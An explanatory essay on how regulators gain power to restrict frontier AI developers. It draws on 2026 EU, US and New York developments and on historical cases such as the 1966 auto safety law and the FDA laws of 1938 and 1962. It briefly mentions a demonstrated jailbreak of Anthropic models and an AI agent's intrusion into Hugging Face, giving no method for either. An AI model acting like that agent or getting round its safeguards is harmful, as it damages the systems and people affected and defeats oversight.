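# How regulators gain authority to restrict frontier AI developers against industry or public opposition

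## What does a regulator need in order to restrict an AI company?

A regulator is a public body with legal power over the companies in an industry, such as a drug agency, aviation authority or banking supervisor. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several governments are now deciding whether to put a regulator over these developers and how much it may demand of them.

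"Frontier" has a loose meaning and several strict ones. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applies it to highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The definition includes models that only might be dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict which ones will be. The paper describes this definition as too imprecise for a statute and suggests starting with the amount of computing used in training. New York did this. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the state's law treats anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as a frontier developer, and as a "large" one if annual revenue exceeds $500 million. California uses the same thresholds.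 The European Union uses a different category, general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk".

Regulatory authority requires both the legal power to impose duties on companies and the practical ability to make them comply. A government can have one without the other. In May 2026 the EU had an AI Act and an AI Office inside the European Commission to enforce it. But The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that EU officials had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The British AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had already tested it. The EU lacked access partly because the Commission's enforcement powers over such models did not begin until 2 August.

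The opposite case occurred in the US a month later. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. It is still doubtful whether the department had the legal power to demand this.

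### Five points at which opponents can stop a restriction

Opponents can stop a restriction at five stages: when legislators write the statute, when they design the agency, when the agency drafts the detailed rule, when it tries to enforce that rule, and afterwards, in court or in the next budget. If the restriction had an independent 80% chance of surviving each stage, it would survive all five about one time in three. In practice, the stages affect each other. For example, a vague statute makes lawsuits more likely, and a small budget weakens enforcement.

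Suppose a regulator learns that a popular model, with the right prompts, can guide an amateur through an attack on a water utility. The regulator wants the developer to withdraw the model until engineers have fixed the flaw. The developer thinks the finding is exaggerated and refuses.

A regulator needs a clause in **the statute** that lets it order a model withdrawn. New York's law has no such clause. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul is still only considering a later addition of "kill switches", emergency mechanisms for isolating or shutting down a model. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* points out that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on frontier models bars officials from reading any of its provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The European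 Commission, by contrast, claims the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

Jay Clayton, who heads the federal government's new Super Intelligence Force, argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But product liability mostly applies after someone has been hurt, so it is little use to a regulator that wants to act on a worrying test result before then.

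If the clause exists, **the design of the agency** determines who may use it and with what staff. New York placed its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside the state's financial regulator and let it write rules, but the attorney general brings the lawsuits. Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, nine months after she signed the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, although specialists from the parent department were already at work. The EU's AI Office can call on a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The imagined regulator needs such experts within days, because without them it must take the word of either the developer or whoever reported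 the water-utility flaw.

**The detailed rule** turns a phrase such as "unacceptable risk" into a test that an official can apply. New York's final text counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than a billion dollars of damage, and the model contributes in one of several listed ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* summarised an earlier version around the time of the signing, which put the number of victims at 100. Small changes like this determine whether the water-utility case falls under the rule, and few people outside the industry follow them. Outsiders cannot follow such changes at the federal level, because the benchmark used to decide which models deserve special scrutiny is classified and the White House has not published the testing framework it finalised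 in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The June letter skipped this stage. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the usual public notice and comment. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The process was fast, but there was no written standard for judging the facts, which the two sides disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) serious enough to make a cyber weapon workable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described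 the same finding as narrow, and the flaws it exposed as minor, already known and within reach of other public models. The company added that applying the same standard to everyone would halt essentially all new releases. A rule written beforehand would have had to state how broad a jailbreak must be to justify a recall.

**Enforcement** begins with gathering information. Under the AI Act, the Commission can send a developer a binding request for information and, if the answers are insufficient, run its own evaluation of the model. It sent the first requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October it was still reviewing the replies, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) noted that a request is not a finding of breach. At that pace, the order about the water-utility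 flaw would spend its first six weeks in information gathering. Tips from outside can help, and New York lets any member of the public report a suspected incident. The EU's general complaints tool, by contrast, does not cover complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. Those go through an anonymous channel for insiders or a separate one for companies that build on the models.

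A regulator also needs the means to make a developer comply. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for any company the law counts as large. A developer might well prefer paying that to withdrawing its main product. A regulator's power to enforce a restriction also depends on how the model was released. Anthropic could obey the June letter in an evening because both models ran under its own control. If it had published the weights, the numbers that make up a model, anyone with enough computing power could have kept running a copy, and an order to the company would have changed little.

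Finally, a regulator needs its restrictions to **survive in court and in the budget**. On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the Commerce Department's letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreign national, but a person who types a prompt and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or source code. The department itself wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The government would probably reply that a rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train a copy on the answers (distillation). The essay counters that the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though an engineer with enough time can reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible, but he too doubted that remote use of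 a model counts as an export. The dispute soon became less urgent, because the government had lifted the controls by 1 July, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

Legislators can limit a power without repealing it by cutting funding for the staff who use it. The imagined regulator might win its lawsuit and still lose half its testing staff to budget cuts the following year. Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau administers the export rules, had to answer questions about the letter at a House budget hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he told the committee no interagency review had taken place and none was required.

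### The restrictions, from mildest to most severe

An order to withdraw a model is the hardest restriction to carry through because the company loses the most from it. Disclosure is the least demanding, since the developer only has to publish how it assesses and limits dangers. Incident reporting also requires the developer to tell the government when something has gone wrong, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. An outside audit lets independent examiners check whether the company does what it has published. Illinois will require one from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

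Under the weaker powers, a company may sell its model unless the regulator objects, so a slow regulator does not hold up the release. Approval regulation bars the release until a regulator has judged the required tests and given permission, which means any delay holds up the developer. Anderljung and colleagues listed this kind of licensing as an option in 2023 and warned about stifling innovation. An order to stop ranks highest because it removes a product that customers already depend on. The ranking is rough, since a suspension of two models for under three weeks may harm a company less than a permanent duty to seek approval for each new one.

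Voluntary schemes are hard to place on this ladder. Trump's June order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it. Earlier drafts had 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. No company is formally required to take part, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That view has some merit, because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel free to decline.

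### Six conditions and two kinds of opposition

Six conditions recur in explanations of why some regulators gain and keep stronger powers. State capacity is the staff, money, knowledge and administrative reach a government needs to carry out its decisions. Bureaucratic independence shields an agency from politicians, for instance through funding they do not control or limits on dismissing the agency's head. Public participation, including written comments, lawsuits and ballot measures, may give a rule legitimacy or give its opponents another way to delay it. A prepared proposal lets legislators act before attention moves elsewhere. A visible harm, such as the July 2026 intrusion by an agent running on OpenAI models into the AI platform Hugging Face, can force a danger that specialists had described for years onto the agenda. A divided industry gives the regulator allies among the companies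 it seeks to restrict.

Such a division already exists. On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, which went well beyond what the government had asked for. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributed this to real concern but also to commercial interest, because large, well-funded companies can handle such reviews more easily than their cheaper rivals.

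Companies and the public also oppose restrictions in different ways. The companies are few, and each knows what a rule would cost it, so lobbyists and lawyers are worth paying for at each of the five points. The companies also hold the models and much of the expertise that a regulator needs. Governments want their investment, which gives the companies influence even when they do not lobby. A company's home government may also take its side abroad. When the EU fined Google €890 million under another digital law, Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

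Public opposition is scattered and usually starts later, once a restriction takes away something people use. People express it through votes, complaints and evasion. More lawyers and engineers help a regulator against a reluctant company but do little to placate angry users. Polls on AI in general do not reliably predict how angry those users will be. In September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but the pollsters did not ask whether they would give up a tool they worked with every day. Anthropic put the number of people affected by the June order in the hundreds of millions.

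Governments' powers to restrict AI companies were uneven in December 2026. Congress had not agreed on a frontier AI law, and the accord that six technology executives signed with Trump in September was voluntary. China had gone furthest towards requiring approval before release, through its 2023 rules on generative AI services.

| Jurisdiction | Strongest restriction | Who can do what |
|---|---|---|
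| European Union | Order to stop | The Commission can demand documents, test models, impose fines and restrict or recall a model |
| California | Incident reporting | Under SB 53, developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days |
| New York | Incident reporting | From 1 January 2027 DIGIT receives reports within 72 hours, and the attorney general can sue |
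| Illinois | Outside audit | From the start of 2027 SB 315 requires independent audits as well as disclosure and reporting |
| US federal government | Order to stop, on a disputed legal basis | The Commerce Department has used export controls; testing before release is voluntary |
| United Kingdom | Testing by consent | The AI Security Institute examines models that developers share with it |
| China | Approval before release; suspension | The Cyberspace Administration registers public-facing generative AI services before launch and can suspend them |

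## Why do legislatures sometimes restrict an industry that opposes it?

Organised companies usually beat a scattered public in a legislature. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A law that makes cars or medicines safer protects everybody, including people who did nothing to get it passed. Each person therefore does best by leaving the campaigning to others, which economists call free riding, and if most people do this, the campaigning never gets done.

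Suppose a proposed safety law would cost five firms $2 billion each and give 300 million people a benefit worth $50 each. The public would gain $15 billion and the firms would lose $10 billion, for a net gain of $5 billion. If one firm can cut the law's chance of passing by five percentage points by spending $20 million on lobbying, it expects to save $100 million, so it will pay even if the other four contribute nothing. A citizen who spends ten minutes, worth $5 to her, writing to her senator breaks even only if her letter raises the law's chance of passing by ten percentage points, and no single letter has that much effect. If everybody gave a dollar, the public could outspend the firm fifteen to one, but each person has little reason to give because she gets the same $50 benefit from the law whether or not she contributes.

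The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry normally acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can do things that companies cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors, holding back substitutes or fixing prices. In return, the industry gives politicians votes and money. The people harmed each lose only a little, so they rarely find it worthwhile to learn about the loss. A senator who refuses favours to ten large industries therefore makes ten determined enemies and gains little support from the voters she has protected, because they barely notice.

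Stigler's best evidence concerned trucks. In the early 1930s every American state limited their weight, and railways wanted low limits wherever trucks competed with them. Stigler found higher limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the average railway haul was long (so trucks threatened railways less) and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His evidence on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists was weaker. More than half of the effects he estimated were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust.

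Later writers called Stigler's theory "regulatory capture", which means that a regulator is steered towards the interests of the industry it oversees and away from the public's. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. He was mainly explaining how industries get laws, which works differently from capture inside an agency.

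He accepted that some laws, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, hurt the industries they cover, but he thought the same theory could explain them. This makes the theory hard to refute, since one can credit almost any result to whichever group organised better. A fair test needs a law that imposes large costs on a concentrated industry, over its objections, without benefiting an organised rival.

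### How a scattered public can win

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson treated Stigler's pattern as one of four. He sorted proposals by whether a few people or nearly everyone would bear the costs, and whether a few or nearly everyone would get the benefits.

| Type of politics | Who pays | Who gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Nearly everyone, a little | A few, a lot | Quotas on imported oil |
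| Interest-group | One organised group | Another organised group | Truck weight limits, with truckers against railways |
| Majoritarian | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | Social Security pensions |
| Entrepreneurial | A few, a lot | Nearly everyone, a little | Car safety standards |

The law in the five-firm example is entrepreneurial, and so is most proposed regulation of frontier AI developers. Wilson's answer to Olson was that a policy entrepreneur can act for a public that has not organised itself. The entrepreneur, who may be a senator, a journalist or a campaigner, typically exposes a scandal, puts the industry on the defensive and ties the bill to a value that few people will publicly reject. Entrepreneurs take on this work for reasons of their own, such as votes, fame or conviction. If a senator gets the imagined safety law onto the evening news, a citizen can hear about it without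 spending ten minutes on research, and only needs to remember the senator's name when she votes in November.

Wilson's account would be weakened if laws of this type regularly passed without an identifiable organiser. It is less useful for forecasting, because many campaigners seek such laws and fail.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argues that business loses influence over legislation when an issue becomes salient, meaning that many voters know and care about it. Politicians then have to worry about those voters, and lobbyists' expertise counts for less. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, and found that managers mostly got the rules they wanted because hardly any voters followed the subject. Legislators deferred to the managers' expertise, and lobbyists faced little competition. If he is right, an industry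 that wins obscure fights should lose conspicuous ones, even with the same money. Repeated business victories on front-page issues would be evidence against his argument.

Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) gives a reason to expect industry to win. Lindblom argued that governments cannot order companies to invest, yet voters punish politicians when jobs disappear, so legislators go easy on business even without lobbying. This structural power of business should protect the largest industries most. If a legislature imposed costly rules on the country's biggest industry without much visible worry about investment, that would be evidence against Lindblom's argument.

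In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon observed that officials' attention to a problem, specialists' work on solutions and the political mood usually develop separately. Occasionally they line up and open a "policy window", when someone with a finished proposal can get it passed. Disasters opened such windows for the American drug laws. If Kingdon is right, the proposal should be older than the event that opens the window, and a strong law that legislators invented from scratch after a shock would be a counterexample. A weakness of the theory is that people tend to recognise a window only after a law has passed.

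### The auto safety law of 1966

In the mid-1960s, American carmakers seemed safe from federal regulation. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) cites a Senate report from the time that tied one in six jobs to making, supplying or servicing cars. The federal government had never regulated vehicle safety. President Truman warned in 1946 that Congress would not "stand idly by" if road deaths continued, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, but for twenty years Congress largely left the matter to the states. Safety campaigns dealt with roads and drivers. The industry also believed that safety did not sell cars, because Ford had advertised a car on its safety features in 1956 and sales were disappointing.

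Doctors were the first to challenge this. In the 1950s they began to distinguish the crash from a "second collision", in which the occupants hit the dashboard or steering column. Manufacturers could make this second collision less deadly even if a driver's mistake caused the crash. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then an academic, both published articles making similar arguments in April 1959. Moynihan later joined the Labor Department and in 1964 hired Nader as a consultant.

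In March 1965 Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety, with Nader as an unpaid adviser. The first three days drew almost no press or senators. In July the chairman and the president of General Motors (GM) came to testify, and Senator Robert Kennedy asked how much the company spent on safety research. They eventually gave a figure of $1.25 million, which covered only outside research. Kennedy then got them to say that GM had made $1.7 billion in profit the year before. GM later put its total safety spending at $193 million a year, but the comparison with its profit had already hurt the company.

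Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which criticised GM's Chevrolet Corvair in particular, came out in November 1965. It sold steadily but not spectacularly, Weingroff (2021) writes in *A Moment in Time*, a federal history of the law. GM had hired a lawyer, who engaged private detectives to investigate Nader. They asked his friends and relatives why he was unmarried and whether he was anti-Semitic. In February 1966, the day after Nader testified to Ribicoff's committee, two men followed him into a Senate office building and a guard became suspicious. Ribicoff's chief counsel, Jerome Sonosky, immediately saw that the incident would help pass a safety law. "Senator, I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed," he told Ribicoff. GM admitted the investigation on 9 March, and on 22 March its president, James Roche, apologised at a televised hearing. The book became a bestseller, and GM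 later paid Nader $425,000 to settle his lawsuit.

President Johnson sent Congress a safety bill on 2 March, a week before GM's admission. The spying scandal therefore helps to explain why the bill became so much tougher, but not why there was a bill. According to the University of Delaware's account, Johnson's version allowed but did not require the government to set safety standards. Ribicoff wanted to require it, and the Senate Commerce Committee added that requirement over the industry's opposition, with a deadline of 31 January 1967 for the first standards. The House then strengthened the bill further.

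The Senate passed it by 76 votes to 0 on 24 June, and the House by 371 to 0 on 17 August (Weingroff gives 317). The companies had fought over the amendments and lost. Once a bill like this is certain to pass, a member who dislikes it gains nothing from voting no, so a unanimous vote can follow a real fight.

The final text of *Public Law 89-563* (1966) required the Secretary to establish vehicle safety standards (section 103). Each standard had to be practicable, objective and necessary for safety, while cost was secondary. Mashaw and Harfst explain that the aim was to force carmakers to develop technology they would not have pursued on their own. Manufacturers also had to notify owners of safety defects. *Automotive News* ran the headline "Tough safety law strips auto industry of freedom", although a Ford vice-president called the law constructive.

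Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader’s ‘Sack of Detroit’*, an essay hostile to the law, gives people other than Nader much of the credit, or blame, for it. The doctors had supplied the theory. Moynihan had paid Nader, and Ribicoff was a senator with a slim majority who wanted an issue. Kenneth Roberts, a little-known congressman from Alabama, had already got Congress to require padded dashboards and other safety equipment in cars the government bought. Quillette claims that carmakers then put almost everything the doctors wanted into all their models. But Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*, an essay from the period, reports that the industry adopted about half a dozen of the 17 features the government ordered for its 1966 cars.

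The revisionist essay is persuasive about how much Nader owed to other people, but much less so in arguing that campaigning was unimportant. It quotes the *Fortune* reporter Dan Cordtz, who found that many supporters of the law called GM's conduct "the most important single factor" in getting a tough one. But GM would have had no reason to hire detectives if nobody had been attacking it. Wilson's account still holds if the entrepreneur was a small group, with Nader as its researcher and public face, Ribicoff and Kennedy holding the hearings, and Moynihan paying the wages.

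The case also fits Kingdon's theory. Road deaths had stayed between 34,000 and 39,000 a year through the 1950s without producing a federal law, so the harm alone was not enough. By 1966, an election year for Congress, deaths had risen to about 49,000 a year, the theory of the second collision was a decade old, and the government's purchasing list offered a model for the first standards. Mashaw and Harfst also point to the reforming mood of Johnson's Great Society and a confidence in technology that came from the race to the moon.

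Lindblom's theory explains this case least well. Congress restricted the largest industry in the country with no recorded votes against, while GM's sales were falling. GM's shares dropped from $105 to $66 over 1966. In *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), David Vogel suggested a revision to the theory, in which American voters let politicians be hard on business when they take prosperity for granted, but protect business when they fear for the economy. This could explain the case, since GM had broken its records for sales and profits in 1965. Structural power may also depend on whether a company can leave. The standards covered imported cars too, so GM could not escape them by building abroad.

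The early and later history of car safety regulation both support Culpepper's theory. Carmakers lost while the hearings were on television. Decades later, when few voters followed car safety rules, the agency that Congress had created mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing. But Mashaw and Harfst attribute much of this retreat to the courts, so fading public attention explains at most part of it.

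The 1966 auto safety law is a real exception to Stigler's theory. No organised rival stood to gain what the carmakers lost, and the companies resisted the provisions that made the law strong. The accident lawyers suing GM fed stories to the press and shared research with Nader, so one could count them as a rival. But they could already sue without the law, and it gave them no share of the carmakers' market.

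An entrepreneur can also win with a weak claim. The new agency later tested the Corvair and found it no more likely to roll over or lose control than some comparable cars. The law's benefits are also disputed. Common Dreams (2016) reported an estimate by the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, that 3.5 million lives were saved between 1966 and 2014, based on a comparison of death rates per mile driven. Quillette objects that this credits the law with the effects of seat-belt and drunk-driving rules, and that death rates were already falling quickly before 1966. Mashaw and Harfst also think much of the decline would have happened anyway. Congress acted on the benefits voters expected, which nobody could have measured at the time.

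### When the industry is divided

So far, all five firms have opposed the law. Suppose instead that it would drive the two smallest out of business and that the largest would gain customers worth $3 billion. The largest firm would still pay $2 billion to comply, but it would come out $1 billion ahead and have a reason to lobby for the law.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, named alliances between moral campaigners and people who profit from the same rule in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983). Baptists in the American South wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked a day without legal competition. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' argument in public while quietly receiving the bootleggers' support. Yandle's theory is a reason to examine a rule's form as well as its purpose.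 In 1977, for example, Congress wrote clean-air rules that pushed new coal power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even where burning cleaner coal would have cost less. Environmentalists got a pollution law, and eastern mines kept a market for their high-sulphur coal.

Large firms often have an interest in safety rules that burden smaller competitors more, as OpenAI may have had when it called for mandatory testing. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives drug testing and the American bank reforms of 2010 as examples of such rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects AI law to have the same effect and thinks that big technology companies are "likely to shape the very rules meant to constrain them". But small firms have political influence too. Stigler showed that when the US government allocated oil import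 quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got only 3.8%.

The best-known dispute over a divided industry concerns the Meat Inspection Act of 1906. In the usual story, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public with its descriptions of Chicago's slaughterhouses, and Congress forced inspection on the meatpackers. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the big packers stood to gain from the law. Federal inspection had begun in the early 1890s, after European governments banned American pork as diseased. The big packers exported meat and were already inspected, while many of their smaller competitors were not. Extending inspection would raise those competitors' costs and put a government stamp on the big packers' meat. At the House hearings in 1906, a spokesman for the packers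 said they had always favoured more inspection.

Other historians have replied that Kolko took this testimony too much at face value. John Braeman, in a 1964 essay, and James Harvey Young, in *Pure Food* (1989), both described how the packers fought hard against the bill that Senator Albert Beveridge got through the Senate in May. The bill would have charged packers for inspections and required dates on canned meat, and their allies on the House Agriculture Committee rewrote it. President Theodore Roosevelt responded by publishing part of his investigators' findings about the filth in the packing houses, and the packers became more eager for a government stamp as their sales fell. The law's scope also casts doubt on the idea that the packers wanted to burden small competitors. It covered only meat that crossed state or national borders, so a local packer who sold within one state was exempt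 until Congress closed that gap in 1967.

Kolko was right that the big packers could accept inspection and even profit from it. But their willingness to accept a law after a scandal is weak evidence that they wanted it beforehand, and the terms they fought over are better evidence of what they wanted than their testimony. The final law made inspection compulsory for interstate trade. It did not require dates on cans, and it had taxpayers pay the $3 million annual cost of inspection.

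## Do disasters create regulatory power?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market until its officials have judged the manufacturer's tests. Congress gave the agency this power in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each after a drug disaster. Most accounts conclude that the disasters produced the laws, but *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the agency by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, gives much more of the credit to officials and their allies in Congress. If he is right, a government can do a good deal to strengthen a regulator before a disaster happens.

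President Theodore Roosevelt signed the first broad federal drug law, the Food and Drugs Act, on the same day in 1906 as the Meat Inspection Act. It banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs from interstate trade, but manufacturers did not have to test drugs before selling them, and officials could act only once a product was on sale. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on mislabelling did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress responded by banning "false and fraudulent" claims, which meant prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to deceive. A company that sold a weed extract called Banbar as a cure for diabetes won its case under this test.

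### Five years with a bill and no law

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, asked the head of the FDA, Walter Campbell, whether the existing food and drug law was adequate. Campbell confirmed its weaknesses, and a group made up mostly of FDA officials and government lawyers wrote a replacement in under three months. The law professor David Cavers belonged to the group and later described the process in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill in June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

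The bill then spent five years in Congress. The food, drug and cosmetics industries sold about $10 billion of goods a year, and most of their firms were small or medium-sized, so almost every representative had some of them in his district. Newspapers depended on drug advertising and barely covered the bill. The *New York Times* put it on the front page once, when there was a disturbance in the Senate gallery. Culpepper expects business to win fights that get this little public attention.

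The law barred the FDA from spending public money to lobby Congress, so its officials put together an exhibition of harmful products that were legal to sell, which a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors". According to the FDA's own history, *Part II*, the exhibits included an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman and a radium tonic that killed its users slowly. The exhibition did not persuade Congress. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to limit the FDA's power to seize mislabelled goods. In 1936 the House killed the bill, 190 to 70, because members wanted the friendlier Federal Trade Commission to police drug advertising.

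Cavers still thought that Congress would eventually pass some law. The companies depended on their customers' goodwill and feared that defeating the bill outright would make people suspicious of their products, so they tried to weaken it instead.

### The elixir deaths and the law of 1938

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacterial infections, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 240 gallons of it as "Elixir Sulfanilamide". More than 100 people died. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981) describes how the FDA assigned nearly all its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining elixir. They went through order slips one by one, and an inspector in South Carolina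 found a bottle on a victim's grave. With help from local officials and doctors, they recovered more than 234 gallons.

The FDA had the legal right to seize Elixir Sulfanilamide only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not, so the FDA could charge the company with misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to seize it.

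Copeland and a House ally, Virgil Chapman, soon introduced bills requiring the government to review a new drug's safety before companies could sell it. Congress added this requirement to the main bill, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938. A manufacturer now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the manufacturer could start selling the drug.

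The FDA's official history credits the public outcry with both this requirement and the passage of the whole bill. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), by Carpenter and Gisela Sin, describes this kind of explanation as the "tragedy narrative" of regulation. In this narrative, a dramatic event exposes a danger in the market, the public protests, and politicians respond. Scholars have offered it as an alternative to Stigler's theory.

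Carpenter objects that somebody had to turn the deaths into a political event. According to a former FDA employee's essay in Asterisk on Carpenter's book, newspapers gave the story limited coverage at first, and most of the victims were Black men, whom the press largely ignored. Public sympathy grew after a report by the Department of Agriculture, the FDA's parent department, drew attention to the death of a young white girl. Ballentine describes many of the victims as children with sore throats, so the victims' identities are less clear than the officials' role in publicising the deaths.

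The essay also claims that the FDA had been seeking the power to approve drugs before 1937. Cavers gives good reason to doubt this. The drafters in 1933 were told to keep the FDA as a policing body that acted after the fact. Cavers thought a licensing system would have been politically impossible and perhaps unworkable, and that the elixir might well have reached patients even if Congress had passed the original bill. FDA officials may have privately wanted more than they asked for. But the most important power in the 1938 law entered the bill only after people had died, so the common reading is stronger than Carpenter's on this point.

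Even after the deaths, the FDA did not win its other fights over its authority. In March 1938, five months after the poisonings, Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission control of drug advertising. Apple growers, who disliked federal limits on the lead arsenate left on their fruit, got the House to add a provision letting any of more than 80 district courts block an FDA rule. The secretary of agriculture said he would rather keep the 1906 law than accept this. Negotiators from the two chambers softened the provision in the last weeks but did not remove it.

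### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug companies in 1959 because of their prices. During his hearings, a former drug executive criticised the industry's misleading advertisements and said some of its drugs did not work. In 1961 Kefauver proposed a law to make companies prove that drugs were effective, give the FDA more control over clinical trials and bring down prices. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the Kennedy White House did not support it at first.

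Meanwhile, the William S. Merrell Company had applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors had expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. She thought many of the clinical reports read more like testimonials than studies. Because approval would be automatic after 60 days, she kept sending the application back as incomplete.

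Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked thalidomide to nerve damage. During the war she had found that rabbit embryos could not break down quinine as adult rabbits could, and she asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. Merrell complained to her superiors, who backed her. Late that year doctors in Germany and Australia independently identified the drug as the cause of a wave of births with missing or shortened limbs. Thalidomide caused roughly 8,000 to 10,000 such cases worldwide.

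The 1938 law had therefore kept thalidomide off the general market, but it did little to control experiments. Merrell had given 2.5 million pills to more than 1,000 American doctors and told some of them that they didn't need to bother much with records. In an interview for FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the FDA historian John Swann said about 17 American babies were affected, including about seven whose parents had brought the drug from abroad.

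None of this helped Kefauver at first. The cardiologist Helen Taussig told Congress about the birth defects in the spring of 1962, and the *New York Times* and the Associated Press carried a few reports, but the coverage faded. His Senate opponents gutted his bill at a meeting he did not know about, a few weeks before the news story that revived it.

Kefauver's staff then tipped off the *Washington Post* about Kelsey. The reporter Morton Mintz, who had never written about drugs, recalled in Nieman Reports that an editor picked him for his "capacity for outrage". His front-page story of 15 July presented Kelsey as the stubborn official who had prevented an American tragedy. Seventeen days later, a Senate hearing revealed how many pills Merrell had handed out. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August and signed the new law in October. Carpenter calls the story "a carefully timed leak",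 and Swann agrees that it was deliberate.

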